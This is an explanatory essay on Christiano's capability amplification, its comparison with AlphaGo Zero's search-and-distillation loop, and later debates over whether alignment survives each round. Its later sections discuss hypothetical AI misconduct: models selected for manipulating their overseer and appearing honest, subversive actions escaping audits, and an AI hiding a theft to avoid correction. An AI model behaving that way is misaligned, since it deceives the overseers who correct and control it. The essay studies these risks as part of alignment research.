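# Paul Christiano's "Capability amplification" and the AlphaGo Zero comparison

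## What capability amplification is and why Christiano proposed it

Capability amplification turns a weak decision-maker into a stronger one by using it many times, which takes much more time and computation than using it once. The name comes from Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification*, a blog post of 2 October 2016 about how people could specify what they want from AI systems more able than themselves. A much shorter post of 19 October 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, argued that a Go program from DeepMind already worked this way. Christiano wrote the first post while he was a doctoral student. According to Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI to work on AI alignment, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team.

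Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its users or overseers want, whether or not it succeeds. A human assistant who misreads a timetable and books the wrong train is aligned in this sense, but one who books the slow train because the operator pays a commission is not. Capability is how good the system is at whatever it is trying to do. Amplification is meant to raise capability, and it is useful for safety only if the system stays aligned as it becomes more capable.

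### The difficulty of defining good behaviour

In this literature, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, but nobody could write down the policy of a competent personal assistant, so engineers train such policies instead. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. Somebody still has to decide which behaviour to reward, and this was the bottleneck that concerned Christiano in 2016.

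The obvious training methods all fall short. A program trained to imitate people can at best match them, and powerful systems are meant to do better. A program trained to win people's approval will take actions that look good to them, so it is limited by human judgment. A simple goal, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, omits other things people want from an engineer, and a full statement of what they want would be enormously complicated. Trainers also can't wait to see how things turn out, because many of the consequences that matter take years or decades to arrive, too late to serve as a training signal.

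Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's approach for newcomers, presents the same problem as a trade-off. If trainers reward a system for the eventual results of its actions, it may discover strategies no human would have thought of. But it will be pursuing a proxy for what the trainers care about, and maximising even a nearly correct proxy could be disastrous. If they instead train it to copy an expert's decisions, or reward each step according to how reasonable it looks, the system stays close to known human behaviour. This is safer, but it keeps the system from becoming much more capable than the expert.

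Christiano proposed defining "a transformation which turns one policy into a 'better' policy" instead of trying to define a good policy. This appealed to him because the transformation doesn't require a definition of the final standard. It only has to improve whatever policy it starts from, and repeating it would eventually produce a good one. He thought the most plausible alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour, but he saw hard philosophical problems there too and expected that in practice it would need to be supplemented by something like amplification.

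### Salt, sugar and the general problem

The post's main example is a question-answering system, A. A person receives a question and must answer it within a time limit, using A and any other tools. The limit might realistically be eight hours, but Christiano uses twenty seconds in the example. By definition, the amplified system, written A⁺, gives whatever answer the person has at the end.

Suppose the question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When asked directly, A replies "I don't know." The person then asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Next, the person asks how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). Comparing the two figures shows that sugar is about six times more soluble, so A⁺ can answer a question that A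 could not.

The improvement in this example came from decomposition, which means splitting a question into easier ones and combining the answers. A already had all the facts, but a person did the decomposition. The example therefore shows that a person with A can do better than A alone, but not that A could have organised the work itself or that decomposition would work on questions with no obvious parts.

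The general problem is likewise to take a policy A and implement a policy A⁺ that is strictly better. To "implement" a policy here means to run a process that repeatedly takes in an observation and produces an action. That process may create any number of agents that run A and let them interact. It may also include people thinking the problem through with whatever other tools they have. For concreteness, Christiano supposes that A takes one second per episode and that the implementation of A⁺ may take a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the process could call A tens of thousands of times in sequence, and many more times with copies running in parallel. When the day is over, A⁺ outputs nothing, so one way for a policy to be better is to handle a longer run of observations before it stops responding.

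So "better" refers only to the quality of what A⁺ does. A⁺ takes far more computation to run than A.

### Four ways to organise the copies

In an appendix, Christiano sketches four ways the calls to A could fit together, each more powerful than the last.

The simplest is preprocessing. For each observation, the process creates an agent running A and asks it to think about the observation and write a useful hint for a copy of itself. It then discards that agent and hands both observation and hint to a "leader", another agent running A, whose reply becomes the action. The pair has twice as long to think as A alone, and Christiano argues only that a hint better than no hint should not be hard to write. (This presumes a leader that can ignore a bad one.)

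In the next arrangement, the leader can create subagents and ask them any number of questions before choosing an action. Preprocessing is the special case with one subagent and one fixed question. This arrangement is more powerful because the leader can choose the questions. It works like the salt and sugar example, with A in the person's role. But it goes only one level deep, so a subquestion too hard for a single subagent remains unanswered.

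Recursion removes that limit by letting every agent create its own subagents. Ought, a non-profit that studied ways of dividing up cognitive work, gives an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, with human workers who each have fifteen minutes. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks for 300 × 5,019 (1,505,700), then for 50 × 5,019 (250,950), and then for the sum of those two results and 5,019 (1,761,669). Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who may split it further. Since this tree of subquestions could grow forever, Ought gives each task a budget of calls, and a worker who delegates decides how much of it to pass down.

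Christiano then adds pointers. A pointer is a reference that an agent can follow, or pass along without looking at what it refers to. His agents can send each other pointers to further agents, and can build a large data structure out of agents and pass on only its root. Ought explains why something like this is needed. A worker asked to sort a list of a million elements could not read the list in fifteen minutes, so a system that had to include everything in full in its messages would fail at the first message. With a pointer, the worker can refer to the list and delegate operations on parts of it.

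Ought observes that recursion and pointers together are enough to make the system computationally universal. Each worker could carry out a single step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, while seeing only the current position on its tape. This means the arrangement itself doesn't limit which programs the workers can execute, but somebody still has to come up with the program.

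The last scheme, which Christiano calls universal amplification, gives the agents a large external memory and lets them run programs on it. The leader now receives only the observation's location in memory, and it can answer by naming a program whose output becomes the action. The observation and the action can therefore be too large for one agent to read or write. In Christiano's example, the leader asks a subagent whether an array in memory can be distinguished from random bytes. The subagent could run a statistical test on the array, whereas the earlier schemes would have needed a great many agents to work through it piece by piece.

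A later note in the post describes a successor, meta-execution, as Christiano's best current proposal and essentially a formal version of the universal scheme. In Ought's account, it replaces each individual worker with a collective, which receives the question "What action should we take in context #1?" The collective gets pointers to the context, which it examines in pieces. Each step of the original computation thus becomes a tree of smaller steps. This takes a lot of computation, but it may improve safety. If reading a whole message would make a worker malfunction, the collective may be able to analyse the message without any worker reading all of it.

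### From amplification to training

An amplified policy is too slow to be of much use by itself, and each further round of amplification multiplies the number of calls. If A⁺ makes a thousand calls to A, amplifying A⁺ in the same way takes a million calls to A, and one more round takes a billion. Distillation, as Cotra calls it, avoids this growth by training a fast model to produce directly what the slow, amplified system would output. The next round then amplifies the fast model.

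Christiano's 2016 version of the loop runs as follows.

1. Start with the empty policy ∅, which does nothing, and call it A₀.
2. Amplify it to get A₀⁺. Since ∅ is no help to anybody, this amounts to people working from scratch with the tools they have.
3. Use A₀⁺ to define a reward function, and train a new agent A₁ on that reward, so that A₁ is better than A₀.
4. Amplify A₁ to get A₁⁺, and repeat.

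In the third step, the slow system judges the fast one. Designing rewards so that the agent that scores best also behaves well is a separate research problem, which Christiano calls reward engineering. He expected the loop to also need semi-supervised reinforcement learning, so that the slow judge has to score only some of the episodes; adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the agent fails; and informed oversight, which gives the judge information about how the agent arrived at its action. He called the whole description very informal. A₁ does not have to match A₀⁺ for the loop to work, as long as it keeps part of the gain.

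Cotra uses a personal assistant as an example. A human expert trains a first model to do an assistant's work, then works for a client with help from many copies of that model. One copy finds a time for the client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and another balances the budget. The expert and the copies together make better decisions than the expert could alone, and a second model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly. For simplicity, Cotra assumes the first model is already close to human level, which makes it a far more capable starting point than ∅.

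By 2017 Christiano had simplified the training step. In the AlphaGo Zero post, the weak policy learns to predict what the amplified system will eventually decide, and training no longer uses a separate reward function.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect capability amplification to be easier than building an aligned system directly. First, amplification starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one it has to produce, whereas the general problem starts from nothing. Second, A⁺ can take a day to do what A does in a second, whereas a finished AI system has to be efficient.

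Rohin Shah, who wrote a companion series of posts on value learning, disputed the first of these in a comment under the essay. He argued that having a weak policy to start from cannot by itself make the problem easier, because anyone who could efficiently turn a weak policy into a stronger one could start with a random neural network and apply the method repeatedly until the full problem was solved. Shah allowed that a strong starting point would help, such as a human handling short inputs over a short time. He put more weight on the extra time and computation, and was optimistic that a person thinking for long enough could surpass present human performance, though amplification also requires the thinking to take a particular structured form.

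This seems right, and it means the case for amplification rests mostly on Christiano's second reason. A day is much longer than a second, but the extra time helps only if good thinking breaks down into pieces that A can handle. Christiano was unsure how much the two advantages would help. He wrote that amplification might contain the hardest parts of alignment, or even be the original problem restated. He thought that result would also be informative, because it would suggest that aligning an intelligent system is largely separate from the algorithmic problem of building it.

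### A change of tone between the posts

At the end of the 2016 post, Christiano judged amplification "less tractable than the other research problems I've outlined" and thought it unlikely to suit machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. He recommended it to more philosophical people who wanted to work on something neglected. A year later, in the AlphaGo Zero post, he called designing a form of amplification that preserves alignment "a tractable problem today" and "an exciting direction in AI alignment".

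Most readers now read the newer post first. Christiano reposted both in January 2019 in the series *Iterated Amplification*, with the AlphaGo Zero post on the 9th under "The scheme" and the 2016 post on the 20th under "What needs doing". The 2016 post's pessimistic verdict therefore comes after the hopeful one, and it puzzled at least one reader. Liam Donovan commented under the repost that the rest of the series had led him to expect a fairly tractable problem, and he asked where he could find an explanation.

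Christiano does not give one in either post. Part of the contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 2016 post already recommended experiments on human collaboration, with a person who thinks for an hour as A. In October 2017 he added the claim that amplification could also be tested with existing machine learning. AlphaGo Zero was a working program whose training followed the same loop, and he proposed building candidate amplification schemes directly into its architecture to see which worked.

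## How AlphaGo Zero learns, and how far the comparison holds

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built several programs to play it. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Both first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

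### From one search to one update

The program contains a single neural network, which takes a board position and outputs p, a list of probabilities for every possible move, and v, a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move. On its own, the network evaluates the current position once, without searching through the moves that might follow.

The looking ahead comes from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on those that look best so far. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, at each step taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours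 or that the search has rarely tried:

U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the average for each move that led there.

Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, and the network gives them p = (0.6, 0.4). After one visit to each, the bonuses are 0.42k and 0.28k, so the search favours the first move. Suppose it then keeps finding better positions after the second move. After 400 visits to the first move and 1,200 to the second, the bonuses have shrunk to 0.06k and 0.01k, so the search now depends mostly on Q rather than on the network's initial preference.

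The program turns the visit counts into search probabilities, π, which in this case are (0.25, 0.75). For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks moves at random with these probabilities, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes some random noise into p at the start of each search, so that the search can try a good move even if the network gave it a low probability.

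When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.64, and raising v to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.25. The second term is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly p predicts the search probabilities. With p = (0.6, 0.4) and π = (0.25, 0.75) it is about 0.81. It falls to its minimum of about 0.56 when p matches π. The last term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

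The improved network then guides the next searches, making them stronger and giving the network better targets. Every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. The new network had to win more than 55% of those games to take over generating the training games. The best network played 25,000 training games per round.

### What the results show about search and distillation

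The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games over roughly 200 rounds. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and defeated Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Christiano had worried about this limit on imitating humans in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero got past it by imitating its own search.

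A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the result on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same algorithm, but with human data) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

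The first and last rows describe the same network. Search adds 2,130 Elo points to its rating, so amplification still made a very large difference at the end of training. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although this estimate is an extrapolation because the gap is so wide.

Not all of the 2,130 points represent skill that distillation failed to capture. In this tournament the program had 5 seconds per move, about twelve times as long as the searches that produced its training targets, and the network wasn't trained on those longer searches. It still learned a lot from the shorter ones. Without searching ahead, it played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which did search ahead, using 176 graphics processors.

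Distillation in Go was therefore useful but lossy. As in Christiano's 2016 loop, each new network only had to keep part of the gain.

### The same discovery in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, developed this loop independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it Expert Iteration. A slow "expert" (a tree search) finds good moves, and a fast "apprentice" (a neural network) learns to predict them and then guides the expert's next search. They compared the apprentice to quick intuition and the expert to deliberate reasoning, a distinction drawn from psychology. The first version of their paper appeared after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before DeepMind published it.

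They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, using a 9 × 9 board and roughly a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's training computation. They measured the two halves of the loop, distillation and amplification, separately. For distillation, they trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so imitation lost almost none of the search's strength. For amplification, they used the same network to guide a search, which won 97% of its games against the ordinary one. Because the network made the search half as fast, a fair comparison gives the ordinary search twice as many simulations, which raised its win rate only to 56%.

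Anthony and colleagues also identified two limits on progress in each round. The next apprentice can't be expected to do better than the expert it copies, so its gain is limited to the expert's lead over the current apprentice. How much of that lead it gains depends on how well it imitates the expert. Christiano's scheme has the same two limits, with a person and many copies of A in place of the expert.

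The Hex result makes it unlikely that the loop depends on some peculiarity of Go or on DeepMind's budget. But Hex, like Go, has exact rules and a definite winner, so the result doesn't show whether the loop would work without them.

### How the parts correspond

Christiano treats the pair (p, v) as the weak policy A and the search as the amplification scheme. Calling the network 1,600 times gives a better move than calling it once, just as calling a question-answering system many times is supposed to give a better answer. Training p towards π is the distillation step. The search improves as p improves, so p "chases this moving target".

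Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement operator, the kind of transformation Christiano had asked for in 2016. Christiano adopts the term and adds that training converges towards a fixed point of the operator, a policy that the operator leaves unchanged. In Go, that would be a network whose p already equals the π the search would produce. AlphaGo Zero's search was still improving on its network's moves after 40 days, so training had not reached the fixed point.

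The comparison is also inexact in its details. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano reposted the essay, raised two corrections, the first about the order of events. Christiano writes that AlphaGo trains both functions with supervised learning and that "once we have these two functions" it picks moves by searching. The reader pointed out that this sounds like AlphaGo Fan, which learned from human games and used tree search only after training, when it played. AlphaGo Zero starts with random, useless versions of p and v and searches throughout its training.

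The complaint about the wording is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument. Each update fits the network to known targets, which is what supervised learning means. The next sentences of the post correctly describe the moving target, which exists only because the search is inside the training loop.

The second correction concerns rollouts, which are fast simulated games that a program plays to the end to judge a position. Christiano describes the amplifier as MCTS plus "a rollout to see who wins". Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, the announcement that Christiano's post links to. AlphaGo Zero uses v to judge positions instead.

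Correcting this error makes the comparison closer in one respect. If AlphaGo Zero used rollouts, every search would use the results of finished games. Its search instead relies mostly on the network's value estimates for unfinished games, much as Christiano's amplified system relies on the judgment of A. (The rules still determine the result of any simulation that reaches the end of a game.) AlphaGo Zero gets most of its outside information from real game results, which enter mainly when training fits v to z. The error obscures this, but it doesn't damage the analogy between MCTS and amplification.

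That information matters because, even in a board game, calling a policy many times in a search is not certain to produce a better one. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), a study of DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, the search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. Those estimates depend on game results, which are scarce because each game gives π for every move but only one winner. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero also does not guarantee improvement when the search runs few simulations, and uses a modified search designed to fix this.

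### What the winner of the game contributes

The largest difference between the two schemes is that Go has an external objective, a measure of success that doesn't depend on the policy's own judgments. If the network predicts a win and then loses, the result z shows that the prediction was wrong. Advice about a career or an economic policy can't be scored this way, at least not soon enough to train on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) names this as the key difference between its method and Expert Iteration, since its goal is only implicit in how a person coordinates the copies.

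Suppose the network rates every position as exactly even and considers all moves equally likely. Q is then the same for every move, the bonus U spreads the visits evenly, and the search returns nearly the same probabilities it started with. The network is already close to a fixed point of the search, even though it can't play Go. If training fitted v only to the search's own values, the network would hardly change, except through the rare simulation that reached the end of a game. AlphaGo Zero instead fits v to the results of games. Even in random games, some positions lead to wins more often than others, so v starts to rate positions differently. The search can then favor some moves over others, and the network starts to improve.

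A policy that matches its own amplified version may be excellent, or it may make mistakes that amplification can't detect, so convergence to a fixed point is not evidence of quality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a similar objection in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach. He argued that AlphaGo works because people already understand tree search. The network learns to shortcut part of a search, which lets the next search go effectively deeper, and the exact score at the end of the game keeps the whole system aimed at winning. He then described a case without a score, in which a recurrent neural network repeatedly updates an internal state and its Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 updates, runs the original for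 another 200 updates from there, trains again on the result, and repeats the process.

Yudkowsky argued that this would fail because, by assumption, the network does not get arbitrarily better at Go by running for longer. The set-up also includes no outside measure of whether the network is improving, only the network's own eventual judgment. On this argument, amplification can take a system only as far as it could have got by thinking indefinitely.

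Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects that people, even if each has only a short time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face". Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might do well, but as he understood the proposal, each simulated person would work for only a day.

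Yudkowsky's example shows that AlphaGo Zero isn't evidence that the loop works without a score, because AlphaGo Zero always had one. But the example assumes that the network stops improving, and the dispute is about whether people would too. Without a referee, people who reason together can still notice contradictions, check a calculation in a second way and abandon a bad approach. It's less clear that these habits are enough on hard questions, or that they persist when the work is divided among many people who each see only a small part.

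Charlie Steiner raised the same difference in a comment under Christiano's post. Steiner wrote that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps p tied to actual results. The network can also play the opponent's moves, so one learned model can serve as both the player and most of the player's environment. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is, in a real sense, "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said that this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

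Steiner later realised that the "tree" in Christiano's scheme was a tree of subtasks, not of possible futures, and thought this made the analogy much tighter. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that A is grounded too, because someone at the bottom of the tree has to answer without consulting A. Steiner accepted this for the training data but not for the amplification step. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random, but a tree of badly answered subquestions gives a bad answer and no sign that it is bad.

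AlphaGo Zero shows that a policy can improve enormously by learning to predict its own amplified decisions, and that this process can be stable. It leaves open whether human judgment can fill the role that the rules of Go play in training v, the estimate of who will win.

### The same ladder for language models

The comparison became more practical when AI companies began training language models to reason at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from advanced technology, described AlphaGo Zero's training as a ladder and asked whether language models could climb a similar one. He credited the idea jointly to DeepMind, Anthony and colleagues, and Christiano.

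In Ord's notation, M₀ is the untrained Go network and M₁ is the network after it has learned from M₀ + search. The sequence continues to M_max, where the network can no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search will choose. M_max + search can still play better than M_max alone.

For language models, M₀ would be an ordinary model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model when Ord was writing. The amplifier would be a long chain of reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1, that calls the model a vast number of times before giving a final answer. Developers would then train M₁ to produce that answer directly, without the hidden reasoning. M₁ could be a new model or M₀ with further training. Repeating the cycle might raise capability much faster than waiting for each new generation of models. Ord considered this a plausible route to AI that improves its own general intelligence.

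Ord cautioned that the process might not work. It could reach a plateau early. Each new model might need many more parameters to learn what the amplified one could do, the process might need too many steps, or each step might take too long. Solving the engineering problems could take years. AlphaGo Zero gives some idea of the scale. If each round took 25,000 games, its longer run went through more than a thousand rounds, and a round of Go takes far less computation than a round of training a large language model.

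AlphaGo Zero provides the least evidence about whether improvement would plateau early. Ord observed that many methods of making a model think for longer eventually stop helping, even with more computation. Once amplification stops helping, it gives the next model nothing new to learn. Ord also raised the possibility that the process might work in some domains, such as mathematics and coding, but not in others. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and coding, so these domains come closest to Go, where each game has a clear winner.

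## What must be preserved at each step

The argument that repeated amplification and distillation could produce a powerful aligned system has the form of a proof by induction. In such a proof, whatever is true of the first case and carries over from each case to the next is true of every case. The argument needs three premises:

1. The first policy, A₀, is close enough to aligned.
2. If Aₙ is aligned, so is the amplified system Aₙ⁺.
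3. If Aₙ⁺ is aligned, so is Aₙ₊₁, the fast model that distillation produces from it.

Every model in the sequence is aligned if these conditions hold without exception, but if they hold only most of the time, the number of rounds matters. If alignment has a 99.9% chance of surviving each round, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. AlphaGo Zero's longer run took more than 1,000 rounds. Smaller steps would make each new model easier to check but would require more rounds.

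The starting point has caused the least dispute. In the 2016 version, A₀ does nothing, so the first amplified system is just people working with their own tools, and Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano himself "reasonably aligned". *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, suggests starting instead with a question-answering system that knows a great deal but can't reflect for long enough to do harm that its overseer would miss. In the AlphaGo Zero post, Christiano asks only for a policy that "wants" to be aligned in some sense, because he expects longer thinking to improve its alignment as well as its ability.

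### Why search fails and longer thought might not

Whether amplification preserves alignment depends on the amplifier. Christiano wrote that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. In Go, winning is all the designers wanted from a move, but a simple goal in the real world omits some of what the designers want. A strong search tends to find the plans where those omissions matter most.

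Suppose a program rates 10,000 plans for raising a company's profits. Its ratings are sensible except for one plan, a fraud, which gets the top score. If the program picked a plan at random, it would choose the fraud one time in 10,000, but if it searched all the plans for the best score, it would choose the fraud every time. Searching improves the program's score but makes it worse at doing what the owner wants.

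"Think longer" might work better because a person with more time can reconsider the goal as well as the plan. Someone who wants to help the company is more likely to notice the fraud after thinking for an hour than for a minute. Christiano claimed only that this might work. In a comment on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he agreed that being confident in any alignment scheme will require understanding deliberation better.

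Dividing work among many copies of a person also differs from having one person think for longer. In an example from the FAQ, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, counts each view three times. Every agent is trying to help, but the result is useless to the operator.

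The FAQ lists two remedies. Reliability amplification combines several fallible answers into a more dependable one. If five copies of a policy are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But because the copies share the same policy, an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Security amplification is therefore meant to reduce the number of inputs that can make the system malfunction, for instance by never letting a single worker read a whole message. The FAQ still describes preserving alignment through amplification as an open problem.

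### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized this part of the argument using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the person inside can't influence the choice of dish, because they don't know the symbols are about food.

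Christiano described to Yudkowsky an amplified system of people who each work for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The workers may all be good people, but their goodness affects only the choices they understand. If the system understands something that no worker does, the workers can't tell whether it is using that knowledge for good or harm.

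Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that aren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned agents can together perform unaligned optimisation, in which case the original problem would remain.

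This reply gives amplification a narrower and more plausible condition to meet, but still a hard one. To compete with reinforcement learning, the copies would have to find good options among an enormous number of possibilities. Christiano said elsewhere that the difficult problem was doing this without introducing malign optimisation. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and settle the question by experiment.

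The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) how the process could accidentally favour manipulative models. Suppose a person runs several copies of Aₙ with different random seeds and stops as soon as one of them produces an appealing plan. Distillation will then favour models that quickly produce plans the person accepts. After a few rounds, the models may have become very good at manipulating that person. If the person also checks for signs of corruption, the process favours models that look honest, whether or not they are. Armstrong thought this fault would be easy to patch, but he worried about faults nobody had thought of.

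### Corrigibility as the property to preserve

Armstrong also objected to the phrase "preserve alignment", because most systems are aligned only in some circumstances. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence what people send or receive. Suppose Aₙ behaves well on a set of tasks Tₙ with possible policies Pₙ. Developers may be able to ensure that Aₙ₊₁ also behaves well on Tₙ with Pₙ. But Aₙ₊₁ is supposed to take on harder tasks, Tₙ₊₁, with more possible policies, Pₙ₊₁, and good behavior on the old tasks doesn't guarantee good behavior on the new ones.

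In a later discussion with Armstrong, Christiano used a stronger definition of an aligned agent. The agent must avoid unaligned actions, and it must also assess a more powerful agent's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including that agent's ability to do the same for its own successor. Armstrong accepted that this definition makes the induction valid but found it far less intuitive. He suspected that such a property would either fail to carry over from one step to the next, be too narrow to guarantee good behaviour, or already contain everything people value, in which case the induction would work but do nothing useful.

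Christiano's candidate for this property is corrigibility. In his broad sense, a corrigible system helps its users stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control. He argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that errors in an agent's corrigibility tend to correct themselves, while errors in its values don't. An agent with a slightly wrong version of its overseer's values will prefer successors with the same wrong version. A corrigible agent may understand those values no better, but it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better.

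Christiano calls the result a "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough will move towards acceptable behaviour and small errors during amplification won't build up. If he is right, the 99.9% calculation is too pessimistic, because later rounds can repair earlier damage.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that the original concept of corrigibility had no such basin. Corrigibility let engineers keep improving a system's other properties, but nothing pulled the system towards corrigibility itself.

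Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce lasting deference. He thought almost any detailed way of reasoning leads away from it, and compared the task to training a mind that keeps believing 51 is prime while it improves in every other respect. Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of task that scales well, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

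Wei Dai, who has commented at length on Christiano's proposals, asked whether a system would remain corrigible when its tasks are divided into small pieces. A skilled translator has a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence. Workers who each see a few words of the sentence can't use that knowledge. Knowing how to be helpful may work the same way, in which case workers who see only small pieces would take requests too literally and misjudge what the user wants. Larger pieces would let them use more of what they know, but would also expose them to the harmful inputs that the division was meant to keep out.

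The system could instead learn what helpfulness involves from books and from people outside it. Dai replied that the same problem would arise, because learning from people in large pieces could corrupt them, while learning in small pieces would miss too much.

Christiano answered partly by lowering the requirement. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the theft to avoid correction or weakened the user's usual means of correcting it. He thought such failures were easier to avoid because they require the system to take active steps.

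Christiano also thought the wording of the subquestions mattered. A worker should ask "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" rather than "What behaviour is best according to those values?" A worker who asks the second question treats the guess as final and has no reason to learn more. He wasn't sure that workers could do all the necessary optimisation this way, though it looked feasible to him. His answer reduces what corrigibility requires, but it doesn't show that workers who see only fragments would recognise an attempt to avoid correction.

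### Exact and inexact copies

If a distilled model copied the amplified system exactly, it would be just as aligned. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation of people the most interesting idea in the proposal, because it avoids a serious problem with training an AI by rewarding results. Developers can test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes and reward an AI for writing one that does. They would find it much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An AI that wrote exactly what a trustworthy programmer would have written could not add a hidden function like this.

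But exact imitation takes more ability than matching someone's results. Yudkowsky pointed out that building a Go program that a scholar can't distinguish from the Japanese master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. He concluded that a system that could copy a person exactly would probably be more intelligent than any human. Developers would need to trust this system before using it to build a trustworthy one.

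Whether an inexact copy can be trusted depends on the kind of error it makes. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less intelligent but otherwise identical. He would not trust a copy merely because people couldn't tell it from a human, since it could still behave differently in ways they can't detect. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He was willing to accept copies that "mess up all over the place", as long as they did no harmful optimisation.

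He relies on informed oversight and on training for the worst case to get such copies. The FAQ describes the oversight as a system of audits. Aₙ₊₁ is more capable than Aₙ but less capable than Aₙ⁺, so Aₙ⁺ can examine its reasoning and penalise anything subversive. Thorough audits take a lot of resources, so they must be rare and the penalties large. If Aₙ⁺ audits 1% of actions and a model gains one point from each subversive action that escapes an audit, the penalty must exceed 99 points for subversion to lose points on average, even if audits never miss anything.

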